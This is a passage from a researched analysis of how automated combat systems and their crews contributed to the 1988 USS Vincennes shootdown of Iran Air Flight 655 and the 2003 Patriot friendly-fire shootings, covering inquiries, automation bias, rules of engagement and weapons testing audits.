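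Rogers insisted in 1992 that "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters," but the evidence shows that the ship was. In December 1988, the International Civil Aviation Organization used navigation data from American naval officers to place the ship well inside those waters, and Crowe conceded the point in 1992. The Pentagon at first withheld a one-line finding in Fogarty's report that the ship had entered them. Crowe argued that the *Vincennes* had a right of innocent passage, but it was chasing boats, not simply passing through. Huynh's essay *Assumed Hostile*, which cites the *Newsweek* story, describes an Omani officer making a similar complaint by radio about the cruiser's 30-knot dash through Oman's waters.

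*Newsweek* was less reliable on other matters. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up and had already cast doubt on a claim that American forces had secretly seized a second Iranian vessel.

The pursuit certainly made the shootdown more likely. It kept the captain's attention on the boats and gave the crew a reason to expect Iranian aircraft to join the fight. Evans argues that Rogers could have gained time by approaching more slowly. The airliner would still have come at the same speed, but the senior officers might have been free to examine it. The pursuit does not explain why the crew called the airliner an F-14.

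### "Robo Cruiser"

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, was the first officer at the scene to criticise Rogers in public. In September 1989 he wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, that the *Vincennes* had behaved aggressively for a month before the shooting. His article supplied the nickname "Robo Cruiser", as the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported. Carlson guessed that the crew felt a need to prove Aegis in the Gulf and "hankered for the opportunity to show their stuff". If he was right, the computer system gave the crew a motive to fight, even if it never gave a wrong answer.

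David Carlson's best evidence that Rogers was aggressive is an incident on 2 June 1988, when Carlson was waiting to take over the *Sides* from Captain Robert Hattan. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers moved in close and ordered the *Sides* to a position about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Hattan protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with him, released the *Sides* from Rogers's control and told the *Vincennes* to back off. In his memoir, *Storm Center*, Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and presented himself as the cautious one. He later accepted that the date was wrong.

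Hattan confirmed the story to Evans, so it does not rest on Carlson alone, although both men served on the same ship. Evans's other evidence of Rogers's character is weaker. He quotes a letter from an unnamed officer who remembered Rogers breaking the rules of engagement in training war games and said the shootdown had not surprised him. The letter is dated 10 September 1989, after Carlson's criticism had appeared, and knowing about the shootdown may have affected how the officer remembered Rogers.

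The main accounts, from *Newsweek*, ABC's *Nightline* and Evans, also share sources and contributors. Evans relied heavily on Carlson, who also appeared on *Nightline*. TCM's listing for that broadcast, *Public War/Secret War*, names Roger Charles, one of the two *Newsweek* authors, as its consultant. The accounts' agreement about the ship's position is convincing because navigation data support it, but their agreement about Rogers's temperament adds much less to what Carlson had already said.

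### The captain's defence

Rogers gave his reasons to Fogarty within weeks of the shooting, which makes them better evidence of his thinking than his later interviews. He knew about the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown during the sea battle on 18 April. The approaching aircraft held a steady bearing and did not answer warnings. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air route, and he was used to seeing airliners at the centre. His missiles would become less effective once the aircraft was within ten miles. His officers also told him that it was descending and had sent a military code.

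Most of this was true, apart from the last two reports, but much of it would have been equally true of an airliner on its way to Dubai. The attack warnings were a fair reason to think an attack was more likely than usual, but they could not show that this aircraft was the attacker. The climb, the civilian code and the timetable were much better clues to the aircraft's identity. The identification supervisor had checked the timetable but did not find the flight, which Cox blames on the dim light, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

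When the ship returned to San Diego in October 1988, Rogers said that "no particular mistake was critical" to his decision and rejected the Pentagon's finding that stress had caused the errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*. This is hard to reconcile with his later emphasis on the reused track number. In *Storm Center* he wrote that the second aircraft, which he says was descending, contributed to his decision. Evans objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before that track reappeared. This only partly answers Rogers, because he then held his fire for more than two minutes, and new information could have influenced him in that time.

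Rogers had an obvious interest in the result, but so did his critics and superiors. Carlson told Evans that the investigators avoided blaming him because they would then have had to blame Rogers, and then Less for giving permission to fire. Carlson was speculating about their motives, but Less and Crowe did have their own decisions to defend, and Fogarty's conclusion that nobody had been negligent suited them both.

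### The *Stark* and the order not to absorb a first attack

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi warplane mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark* in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors, according to Newsweek's *Long Memories In Tehran*. The crew had seen the aircraft coming but did not fire. Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, had studied how crews run the combat centres of American aircraft carriers. He writes in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990) that the *Stark*'s crew failed to treat the aircraft as a possible enemy or ready their missile defences.

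The Pentagon then revised the rules of engagement. Crowe said the new version clarified a captain's authority to act against hostile intent and stressed that he did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the American authorities issued a notice asking aircraft over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and warning that those that failed to identify themselves could be at risk. After the battle of April 1988, President Reagan went further and let ships engage Iranian vessels attacking neutral merchant ships.

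The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the rules of engagement were a permissive cause of the shootdown, meaning that they allowed it without making it happen. The rules support this view. According to the US Department of Defense, a captain had to identify an aircraft positively before firing unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, which he judged himself. Local orders also told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General Crist had this order changed after the shooting. But the rules did not require Rogers to fire, and he let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had permission to fire.

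It is harder to say how much the *Stark* attack changed the orders. Crowe's statement that the new rules clarified captains' authority implies that captains already had some. The bluntest sentence in the orders, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", comes from a regional operations order that may be older than the attack. Part of the same section carries a change dated September 1986, before the attack, and warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft behaving normally until the last moment. A crew that took this warning seriously could hardly treat airliner-like behavior as proof that an aircraft was harmless.

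The attack on the *Stark* may therefore have changed captains' fears more than their legal authority. Fogarty listed it among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Rochlin replies that the *Vincennes* crew, unlike the *Stark*'s, were already suspicious and ready to fight, so only the memory of the consequences of the *Stark*'s failure was left to influence them. Stricter rules might not have saved Flight 655, because the crew believed that they had identified an F-14. A rule demanding positive identification in every case would have stopped them only if it had required someone to see the aircraft, and no American fighters were overhead to do that.

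### What the *Sides* saw

The *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, and Carlson did not consider it a threat. Rochlin first used this as evidence against Aegis, writing that "in precisely the same circumstances" the simpler ship succeeded where the advanced one failed. Later in the paper, he conceded that the *Sides* was under less pressure and a less valuable target.

By his own account, Carlson accepted the cruiser's report of an F-14 but decided that the aircraft was harmless, whereas Cox writes that he judged it to be an airliner. Carlson's reasons were that it was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, and that he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Iranian military aircraft usually turned away when an American ship pointed a missile-guidance radar at them, so he ordered his crew to point one at this aircraft. It flew on, as an airliner would, since airliners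 normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar.

Rogers's crew also meant to illuminate the aircraft with a guidance radar, but the tapes show that they did not manage it before he decided to fire. Starting when the aircraft was about 20 miles away, the missile supervisor repeatedly requested a guidance radar, but the computer rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. It assigned one only after Rogers had turned his firing key. An officer on the *Vincennes* nevertheless remembered that the aircraft seemed to veer towards the *Montgomery* after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate the plane.

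Two sailors on the *Sides* read a civilian code from the plane and correctly concluded that it was a "Haj flight", the crews' name for the regular service. They said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson, the captain, says he found out only after the missiles had hit. Communication therefore broke down on the *Sides* too, although Carlson made a safer decision than Rogers.

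The two ships had much of the same information. A data link passed tracks between them, and radar and IFF on both showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. But only the *Vincennes* had picked up the stray military code, so Carlson heard the mistaken conclusion without seeing the reading that led to it. Carlson also checked the altitude on a console himself, while Rogers left this to others.

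Carlson's and Rogers's situations differed much more. The *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gunfight. The aircraft was going to pass to one side of the *Sides* but was heading almost directly for the *Vincennes*. Carlson had to decide whether it threatened his own ship, while Rogers was also responsible for the *Montgomery*. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of Aegis, but it does show that a captain who believed the aircraft was an F-14 could hold his fire on the evidence available that morning.

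Carlson's account has some weaknesses. Fogarty's timeline places Carlson's judgment at 06:53 Greenwich time and records that he noted an altitude of 11,000 feet. Carlson told Evans that he made the judgment before Rogers announced his intention to fire. That announcement came at 06:51, when the aircraft was at about 7,000 feet. Fogarty estimated some of his times, so Carlson may be right about the order. But the investigators had no data tapes from the *Sides* that could settle the question, and by 1992 it was widely known which captain had been correct.

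### The silent frigate

Neither Rogers's decision to chase the boats nor the rules that let him judge hostile intent came from the computer. Both reduce the blame that can be placed on Aegis, but the false F-14 report and the hard-to-read displays remain part of the case against it. Rochlin suggests that without Aegis the shootdown might never have happened. The system's reputation was one reason the ship was there. The Secretary of Defense had sent the *Vincennes* over the objection of the Navy's top admiral, and Crowe defended the choice on the grounds that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Aegis was therefore part of the history of the accident, but this does not show that its computers misled anyone.

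Carlson's silence is more relevant to the warning about the human check, because he met Borning's conditions for catching a mistake better than Rogers did. He had more time, his own radar and some willingness to doubt. He was astonished to hear that the *Vincennes* intended to fire but did not object. He told Evans that he had thought of the Aegis cruiser and its intelligence team and concluded, "He must know something I don't know."

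In 1989 Carlson had explained it differently, writing that he did not think to push for another look at the IFF reply. Hindsight may therefore have shaped his later explanation, but he also told Evans that he shared responsibility for the deaths, which he probably would not have done if he were inventing an excuse. If the later explanation is accurate, he trusted the reputation of a better computer whose data in fact agreed with his own. A new IFF query might have helped, though an earlier one had not changed minds on the *Vincennes*.

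## What the inquiries into the Patriot shootings found

In both Patriot shootings the computer went wrong first, displaying an enemy missile that did not exist, and nobody corrected the error in time. On the *Vincennes* the computer had the right data and people misreported it, so the 2003 shootings are a fairer test of the 1980s warnings than the 1988 shootdown. The computer went wrong in different ways in the two Patriot cases, and investigators had far better evidence about the Tornado than about the F/A-18.

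A Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado while the US Army carried out its own investigation. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published the board's findings as an unranked list of eight contributory factors. The American authorities released only brief summaries of their own conclusions.

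### How Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

When the Tornado's pilot began his descent towards Ali Al Salem, the aircraft met Patriot's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles in service around the world. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that Nancy Leveson supervised, McCarthy (2013) suggests that the programmers did this because the Army sends Patriot to many countries and the software has to recognise whatever it encounters there. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

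One of the criteria the computer used to reach its classification was the lack of an IFF reply. The crew, who saw the missile symbol and got no answer to an IFF query, could easily have taken the lack of an answer as confirmation, even though the computer had already taken it into account.

The Tornado did not identify itself because its transponder had a fault. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. The board's best explanation was a power failure that did not set off the cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the transponder off.

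These findings clear the two dead men of the errors that early reports blamed on them. Another Patriot battery first heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion. News stories then said that the crew had failed to switch on their transponder. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that they had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The RAF board found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights. It faulted the planning, because the people who wrote the procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed.

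The battery should have had a second way to recognise friendly aircraft. All coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy explains that the headquarters normally sends such codes over a data link. Without one, the soldiers would have had to get the codes some other way and type them in.

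The RAF board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them might not have saved the Tornado. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The missing data link probably did more harm, because it cut the Patriot crew off from the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. McCarthy doubts that the radio relay could have helped once the symbol was on the screen, because messages took too long to pass. But the headquarters could have used it earlier to tell the crew to narrow the classification criteria, which the crew could do from their own console.

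The crew then had about a minute. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army had taught this crew to recognise threats in general, with little on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting briefly was therefore the best response, but their training had prepared them to act quickly. That training was not unreasonable, because a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile will turn away may not survive. The Times described the crew as inexperienced, while the Ministry of Defence called them fully trained. Both may be accurate, since the Army later decided that its training standard was too low.

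It is not clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew deciding to fire, while Hawley, the Army psychologist, blames both shootings partly on the automatic mode. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to stop the launch rather than to approve it. In either mode, a person could have prevented it. The Tornado shootdown therefore fits the warning about the human check, because the computer's output was wrong and the people with the authority to stop the launch had too little time and information, and their training had made them too ready to trust the computer.

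The warning about unforeseen conditions fits less well. The program seems to have done what its specification required, but the specification was wrong for Kuwait in March 2003. It is hard to believe that nobody at the Army or its contractor had thought of an aircraft descending to land, or a transponder breaking. The mistake was a bad trade-off, rather than an overlooked condition like the moon. Whoever set the criteria accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer missiles, and nobody revisited that choice for a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

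### The transponder as the whole explanation

Officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the failure of the Tornado's transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the battery's crew had not been negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*). A week later, British ministers told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004). They listed the transponder alongside Patriot's wide criteria and its rules of engagement, which the RAF board had found too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this kind of mistake.

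The two governments agreed on the facts. The RAF board also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But tighter criteria would probably have prevented it too, and a working data link or a crew that waited might have. When several things all had to go wrong, it is true of each one that the aircraft would have landed without it. Central Command singled out the missing Mode 4 reply, which was the failure on the British side.

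The transponder is also a poor choice because IFF failures were common. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war as a whole. In a briefing that Government Executive described in July 2003, the Army's Center for Lessons Learned said that electronic identification had low reliability and that queries from too many radars had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier exercises. A weapon that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility depends on nearly every transponder working nearly all the time, and the Army had good reason to know that transponders were not that reliable. Within weeks of the shootings, the Los Angeles Times had pointed out that broken or inactive transponders seemed an unlikely explanation for three separate incidents.

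### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, some Patriot commanders wanted to check targets again before the system fired. But according to Hawley, the automatic mode that Patriot had inherited from Safeguard gave operators few chances to influence an engagement under way. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles, so the batteries stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby.

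This was the arrangement when Lieutenant White flew past Karbala on 2 April. Combining Hawley's account with Central Command's summary, which Ricks reported, gives the following sequence:

1. A Patriot battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. The battery told the battalion's command post, where soldiers also designated the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what seemed to be the same missile. Its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending.
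3. The tactical director at the command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and standby was all that had been holding them back. The first available launcher fired.
5. The missiles were PAC-3s, which carry their own radar seekers and destroy a target by hitting it. They searched for a ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

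Hawley says the tactical director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. Either he did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or he forgot it under pressure. The safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown depended on everyone remembering that making the batteries ready now meant firing.

The published accounts do not agree on all of this, as the table shows.

| | Central Command, as Ricks reported it | Riggs's unnamed sources | Hawley |
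|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | The F/A-18, displayed as a missile | A false track, with the F/A-18 nearby |
| What the command post ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers brought up to operate | Launchers brought to ready |
| Why the launcher fired | It had an order to launch | The order began an automatic sequence | It was in automatic mode |

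Hawley's version of the order is the most believable. He had read documents from the boards of inquiry and talked to the officer who led the Army's investigation, and Riggs, whose sources were probably soldiers, had reported much the same order years earlier. Central Command may have described the order by its effect, since Hawley says it was tantamount to an order to engage. The difference still matters, because nobody decided to fire in Hawley's version, whereas in Central Command's a man decided to fire at what he thought was a missile.

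In both versions, people accepted the false track first. According to Ricks, Central Command said the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Riggs's sources add that the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the target, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one battery's own position. In 1980, duty officers at American command posts had doubted a false attack warning partly because their screens showed different things. The matching screens near Karbala were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the batteries had the same kind of radar, ran the same software and reported to the same command post. Borning had worried about this loss of independent information.

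If Riggs's sources are right, one battery did catch the error. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 in White's pair changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen. The officers had orders to launch, but they checked the flight data more closely and did not fire. Alpha was further back and had more time. The next day, the battery that had taken part in White's shooting saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. With the same equipment and much the same training, officers decided differently once they had time or a reason for suspicion.

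The F/A-18 shooting supports part of the warning about the human check, because people let a wrong classification through when they had little time or independent information. Smith's dilemma about letting people intervene is a better description of the launch itself, in which a person unknowingly removed the last safeguard. Commanders had improvised a human safeguard during the war, and it combined badly with an automatic mode designed decades earlier.

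### Ghosts from neighbouring radars

None of this explains why Patriot showed a ballistic missile, and Central Command offered no explanation in its summary. The best public explanation was Postol's guess that two batteries' radars had interfered with each other. By his formula, a timing error of ten microseconds between two radars places a ghost target 1.5 kilometres from the real aircraft. If the error grew by about seven microseconds every second, the ghost of even a slow aircraft would appear to move away from it at a kilometre a second, or roughly three times the speed of sound. These figures are only illustrative, but Iraq's missiles flew at about that speed.

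According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol thought Patriot might then have linked such ghosts to real aircraft nearby. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told the magazine that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together and had not trained that way in peacetime.

Postol's theory was informed speculation at the time. Hawley's 2017 account makes it much stronger for the F/A-18, because he also attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, or at least with them. He gives no technical details, so he confirms the kind of cause Postol proposed but not the geometry. The theory has gained no similar support for the Tornado. The RAF board found that the aircraft's own flight path met the criteria, which can be explained without a false track.

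Postol also blamed the missile's homing device. He thought it should have searched only a small area around the predicted target, but the missile made a large course correction to reach an aircraft on a very different path. Hawley describes the event more mildly, saying that White was in the wrong place at the wrong time. This understates the problem, because if interference tends to create ghosts near real aircraft, and the missile will home in on whatever it finds near a ghost, friendly aircraft will often be in the wrong place.

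Riggs's sources said that an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but that the launchers fired before anyone did. This check would have exposed an aircraft with the wrong symbol, but it might have missed a ghost target caused by interference if the ghost appeared to move at a missile's speed. Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire suggests that the data looked wrong in at least one case, though nobody has published the readings.

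This fault looks more like the moonrise at Thule than any other in the three shootings, because it apparently came from radars operating normally in a combination that nobody had planned for. It is harder to say whether the software followed its specification. In the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon testing, called Patriot's radar excellent but doubted that the programmers had made proper use of its data to tell aircraft from missiles. If he was right, the fault might have been an ordinary programming error.

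By April, the soldiers already knew about the false tracks. Riggs and his crew had seen them in Kuwait weeks before the invasion. On one occasion a Raytheon employee burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem for his superiors. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but according to an internal Army briefing that Pike found on a public Army website, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The designers may not have foreseen the interference, but the Army had a warning about it on file before it killed anyone and had not told the pilots.

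Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice. This gives some support to the warning about testing, because engineers who can't recreate a fault that soldiers have already shown them are unlikely to find such a fault in advance.

### The tactical director's reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to Ricks, and White's father said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of a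 news story from that month, reports that investigators also found violations of launch procedures. It gives no details, so we can't tell how serious the violations were or who committed them.

The case against the director has some merit. He should have known what mode his batteries were in, and Alpha Battery's officers showed that someone could stop and look even with an order to fire. But the Army board thought he should have stopped a missile already in flight. According to Riggs's sources, the screens showed the target destroyed a few seconds after launch, and the soldiers were celebrating. The director believed that a ballistic missile was about to hit his own troops, and he had just been surprised by a launch he did not intend. He would have had to work out within those seconds that the target was an aircraft.

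Punishing him would also have left the next director with the same launchers on standby, the same automatic mode and an order whose effect differed from its plain meaning.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war, and it published a short summary in January 2005. Its members heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command, Raytheon and others. They judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success and identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

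The members were "puzzled" that a known weakness in Mode 4 had never received enough support to be fixed properly. They asked for other protections too, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The next shortfall was in sharing data between systems. The board found that the links and the software needed to match one system's tracks with another's did not exist, although commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar planes exchanged data and agreed about what they were tracking. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion was sometimes weak, as it was for the battery that shot down the Tornado. Shared data would not have solved the whole problem, however, since the soldiers near Karbala communicated well enough to reinforce one another's mistake.

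The board's members also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The Army had set up a largely automatic system and trained operators to trust it, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and very many friendly aircraft. Even the F-16 incident fits this criticism, since Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover and left their battery running automatically. The members wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

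A Raytheon spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the three main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. This matched the Defense Science Board's summary, but he did not mention that the third concerned Patriot itself, which Raytheon makes. The magazine also reported that the board had suggested there were too many Patriots in the theatre. The published summary describes the deployment as large, but not as too large.

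The Defense Science Board wrote that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". Broken recorders may be part of the reason. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shooting was working, and soldiers had long complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. McCarthy says that the battery in the Tornado case did have a recorder. If both are right, no declassified file will ever provide a second-by-second record of the F/A-18 shooting like the one the *Vincennes* tapes gave Fogarty.

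The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and so are the Army boards' reports, although Hawley has quoted phrases from them. Outsiders therefore can't check what the classification software required, how the interference arose, what the soldiers told investigators, or whether the boards considered explanations that they left out of the summaries.

### Hawley's study of the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. Their explanation, which Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, sets out, begins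 long before the war:

- Designers automated Patriot's functions and left the operators to take care of whatever the system could not handle. They paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them.
- Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach training or battle procedures.
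- Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged the Army to teach crews to trust the system without question. Instructors drilled them in routines and gave them little practice in judgment.
- The Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, both in the batteries' control stations and in the battalion command posts.

Hawley concludes that these conditions produced automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. He puts most of the blame on the people who designed the system, tested it and taught soldiers to use it, and relatively little on the operators. He also calls Patriot's automatic mode brittle, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators were supposed to handle those, but soldiers who had learned only fixed drills were brittle in much the same way, so they and the program were likely to fail in the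 same circumstances.

The Army's own investigators were at least as harsh. In the passages Hawley quotes, they criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to the lessons-learned briefing, the Army had for 12 years trained tactical control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. Their skill at tracking ordinary aircraft had declined, as Bainbridge had predicted for people who rarely do a job by hand.

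Hawley's account is persuasive about how the Army got into this position, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone was thinking. General Vane had asked him to explain how the Army reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, not to investigate them again, and Vane had already complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley also had a stake in the answer because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992. However, the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion and finished its work four months before his first briefing, and the RAF board also listed trust in the system among the causes. Hawley and the two boards drew on some of the same American evidence, so their findings are not fully independent, but they had different employers and different reasons for investigating.

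A lack of information can also easily be mistaken for automation bias. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol, got no IFF reply and had no wider picture of the airspace. Even a sceptical crew might have fired on that evidence, and calling them biased implies that they ignored better evidence. Misplaced trust is a more convincing explanation for the shooting near Karbala, where operators could have called up further data by pressing a button and where, a day later, soldiers who distrusted the system did not fire. In both cases, a less trusting crew would still have needed something to check the computer against.

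### What changed after 2003

The Air Force reacted first. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley writes that this in effect removed Patriot from the defence against ballistic missiles. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

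The Army later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the system can't engage a track in this setting until an operator explicitly consents. This removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, because preparing a launcher no longer amounts to permission to fire. It also partly reverses the decision to rely on automatic operation. But it only guarantees that an operator will be asked, and the battery that shot down the Tornado already had an operator who could be asked.

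Better answers depend on training, and the Army did less to improve that. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught soldiers how to query the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. His team also ran a trial course built around difficult cases and expert instructors, with good results. The Army bought some of the extra training equipment but did not adopt the teaching method or substantially lengthen the courses. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had time to become experts. After a later test of Patriot, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, reported that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

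According to Hawley, crews in tests of upgraded software still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Engineers were also still working on the false tracks. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said a new version of Patriot's hardware and software was intended partly to reduce them and to improve identification through Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. DOT&E reported the test results in a classified document in April 2018.

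## What tests had shown beforehand

Everyone who investigated the shootings already knew the outcome. Fogarty knew that the aircraft was an airliner, and Hawley knew that the missiles on the Patriot screens did not exist, so both could easily see warnings in details that had seemed unimportant at the time. Documents written before the shootings are less affected by hindsight. They also bear directly on the warning about testing, because they show what the Navy and the Army could learn in peacetime and what they did about it.

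### An audit of six weapons

In 1983 Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, because it suspected that the armed forces were not testing weapons realistically. In June 1987 four members of the House asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether testing had improved. One of the four, Denny Smith, said on television after the shootdown that Aegis radars had kept failing in tests. GAO published its answer, *Weapons Testing*, on 26 July 1988, 23 days after the *Vincennes* fired.

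The auditors did all their fieldwork between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown, although the study's date makes it look like a reaction to it. *Machine Failing* notes this and cites an Associated Press story of 9 July about the poor marks Aegis had received in the classified version. GAO's published pages on Aegis do not mention the *Vincennes*.

The auditors chose six of ten major non-nuclear weapons that had recently qualified for full production, favouring recent ones with similar missions. The six were an Army scout helicopter, the Aquila drone, the Tomahawk cruise missile, the Maverick air-to-ground missile, a night navigation and targeting system for aircraft, and Aegis as fitted to a new class of destroyer. The auditors asked the same questions about each, such as whether the crew was typical and whether the targets behaved like real ones. They took their standards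 from the Pentagon's own directives and counted a problem only if it could affect the conclusion about whether the weapon worked.

In all six cases the testers had put too little realistic stress on the equipment, and in five they had also put too little on the people. In four cases the operators were unusually skilled "golden crews". For four weapons, the services reported that a requirement had been met when it had not. GAO concluded that the tests made weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat. It accepted that time, money and safety made some problems unavoidable, but wrote that many others were avoidable.

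In *Weapons Testing*, her testimony to a House panel that September, Chelimsky (1988) added that in some tests the weapon had succeeded but its intended mission had failed. She did not name the weapons, but this is a fair description of the *Vincennes*, where Aegis tracked its target accurately and hit it.

### Aegis on land and at sea

The destroyers were to carry a newer version of the cruisers' radar. In 1986 the Navy tested it at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, where it could track aircraft but not fire missiles. The radar there had one face instead of four and a commercial power supply, and its computers and programs were not the production versions. In 1983 an admiral who ran the Pentagon's previous test office had rejected a draft test plan because he thought Moorestown was not realistic enough. He wanted live missile firings before the Navy committed to production.

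*Machine Failing* cites the differences between the tested and fielded versions as one sign that Aegis reached the *Vincennes* without proper testing. But these differences concerned a radar for destroyers that would not go to sea until 1990, so they are weak evidence about the testing of a cruiser already in the Gulf.

The trials of the *Ticonderoga*, the same class of ship as the *Vincennes*, are much better evidence. The Navy tested her Aegis system at sea in 1983 and 1984 with real missiles and target drones. According to GAO, the crews in the cruiser trials could work out roughly when an attack would come, from where, and what kind of target it would be:

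- Before tests with electronic countermeasures, aircraft dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) and then left the area, which gave away the time and direction.
- Written notices gave the time to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the drones, so the crew could infer the type of drone.
- Because of safety rules and the shape of the range, drones could come from only one predictable sector.

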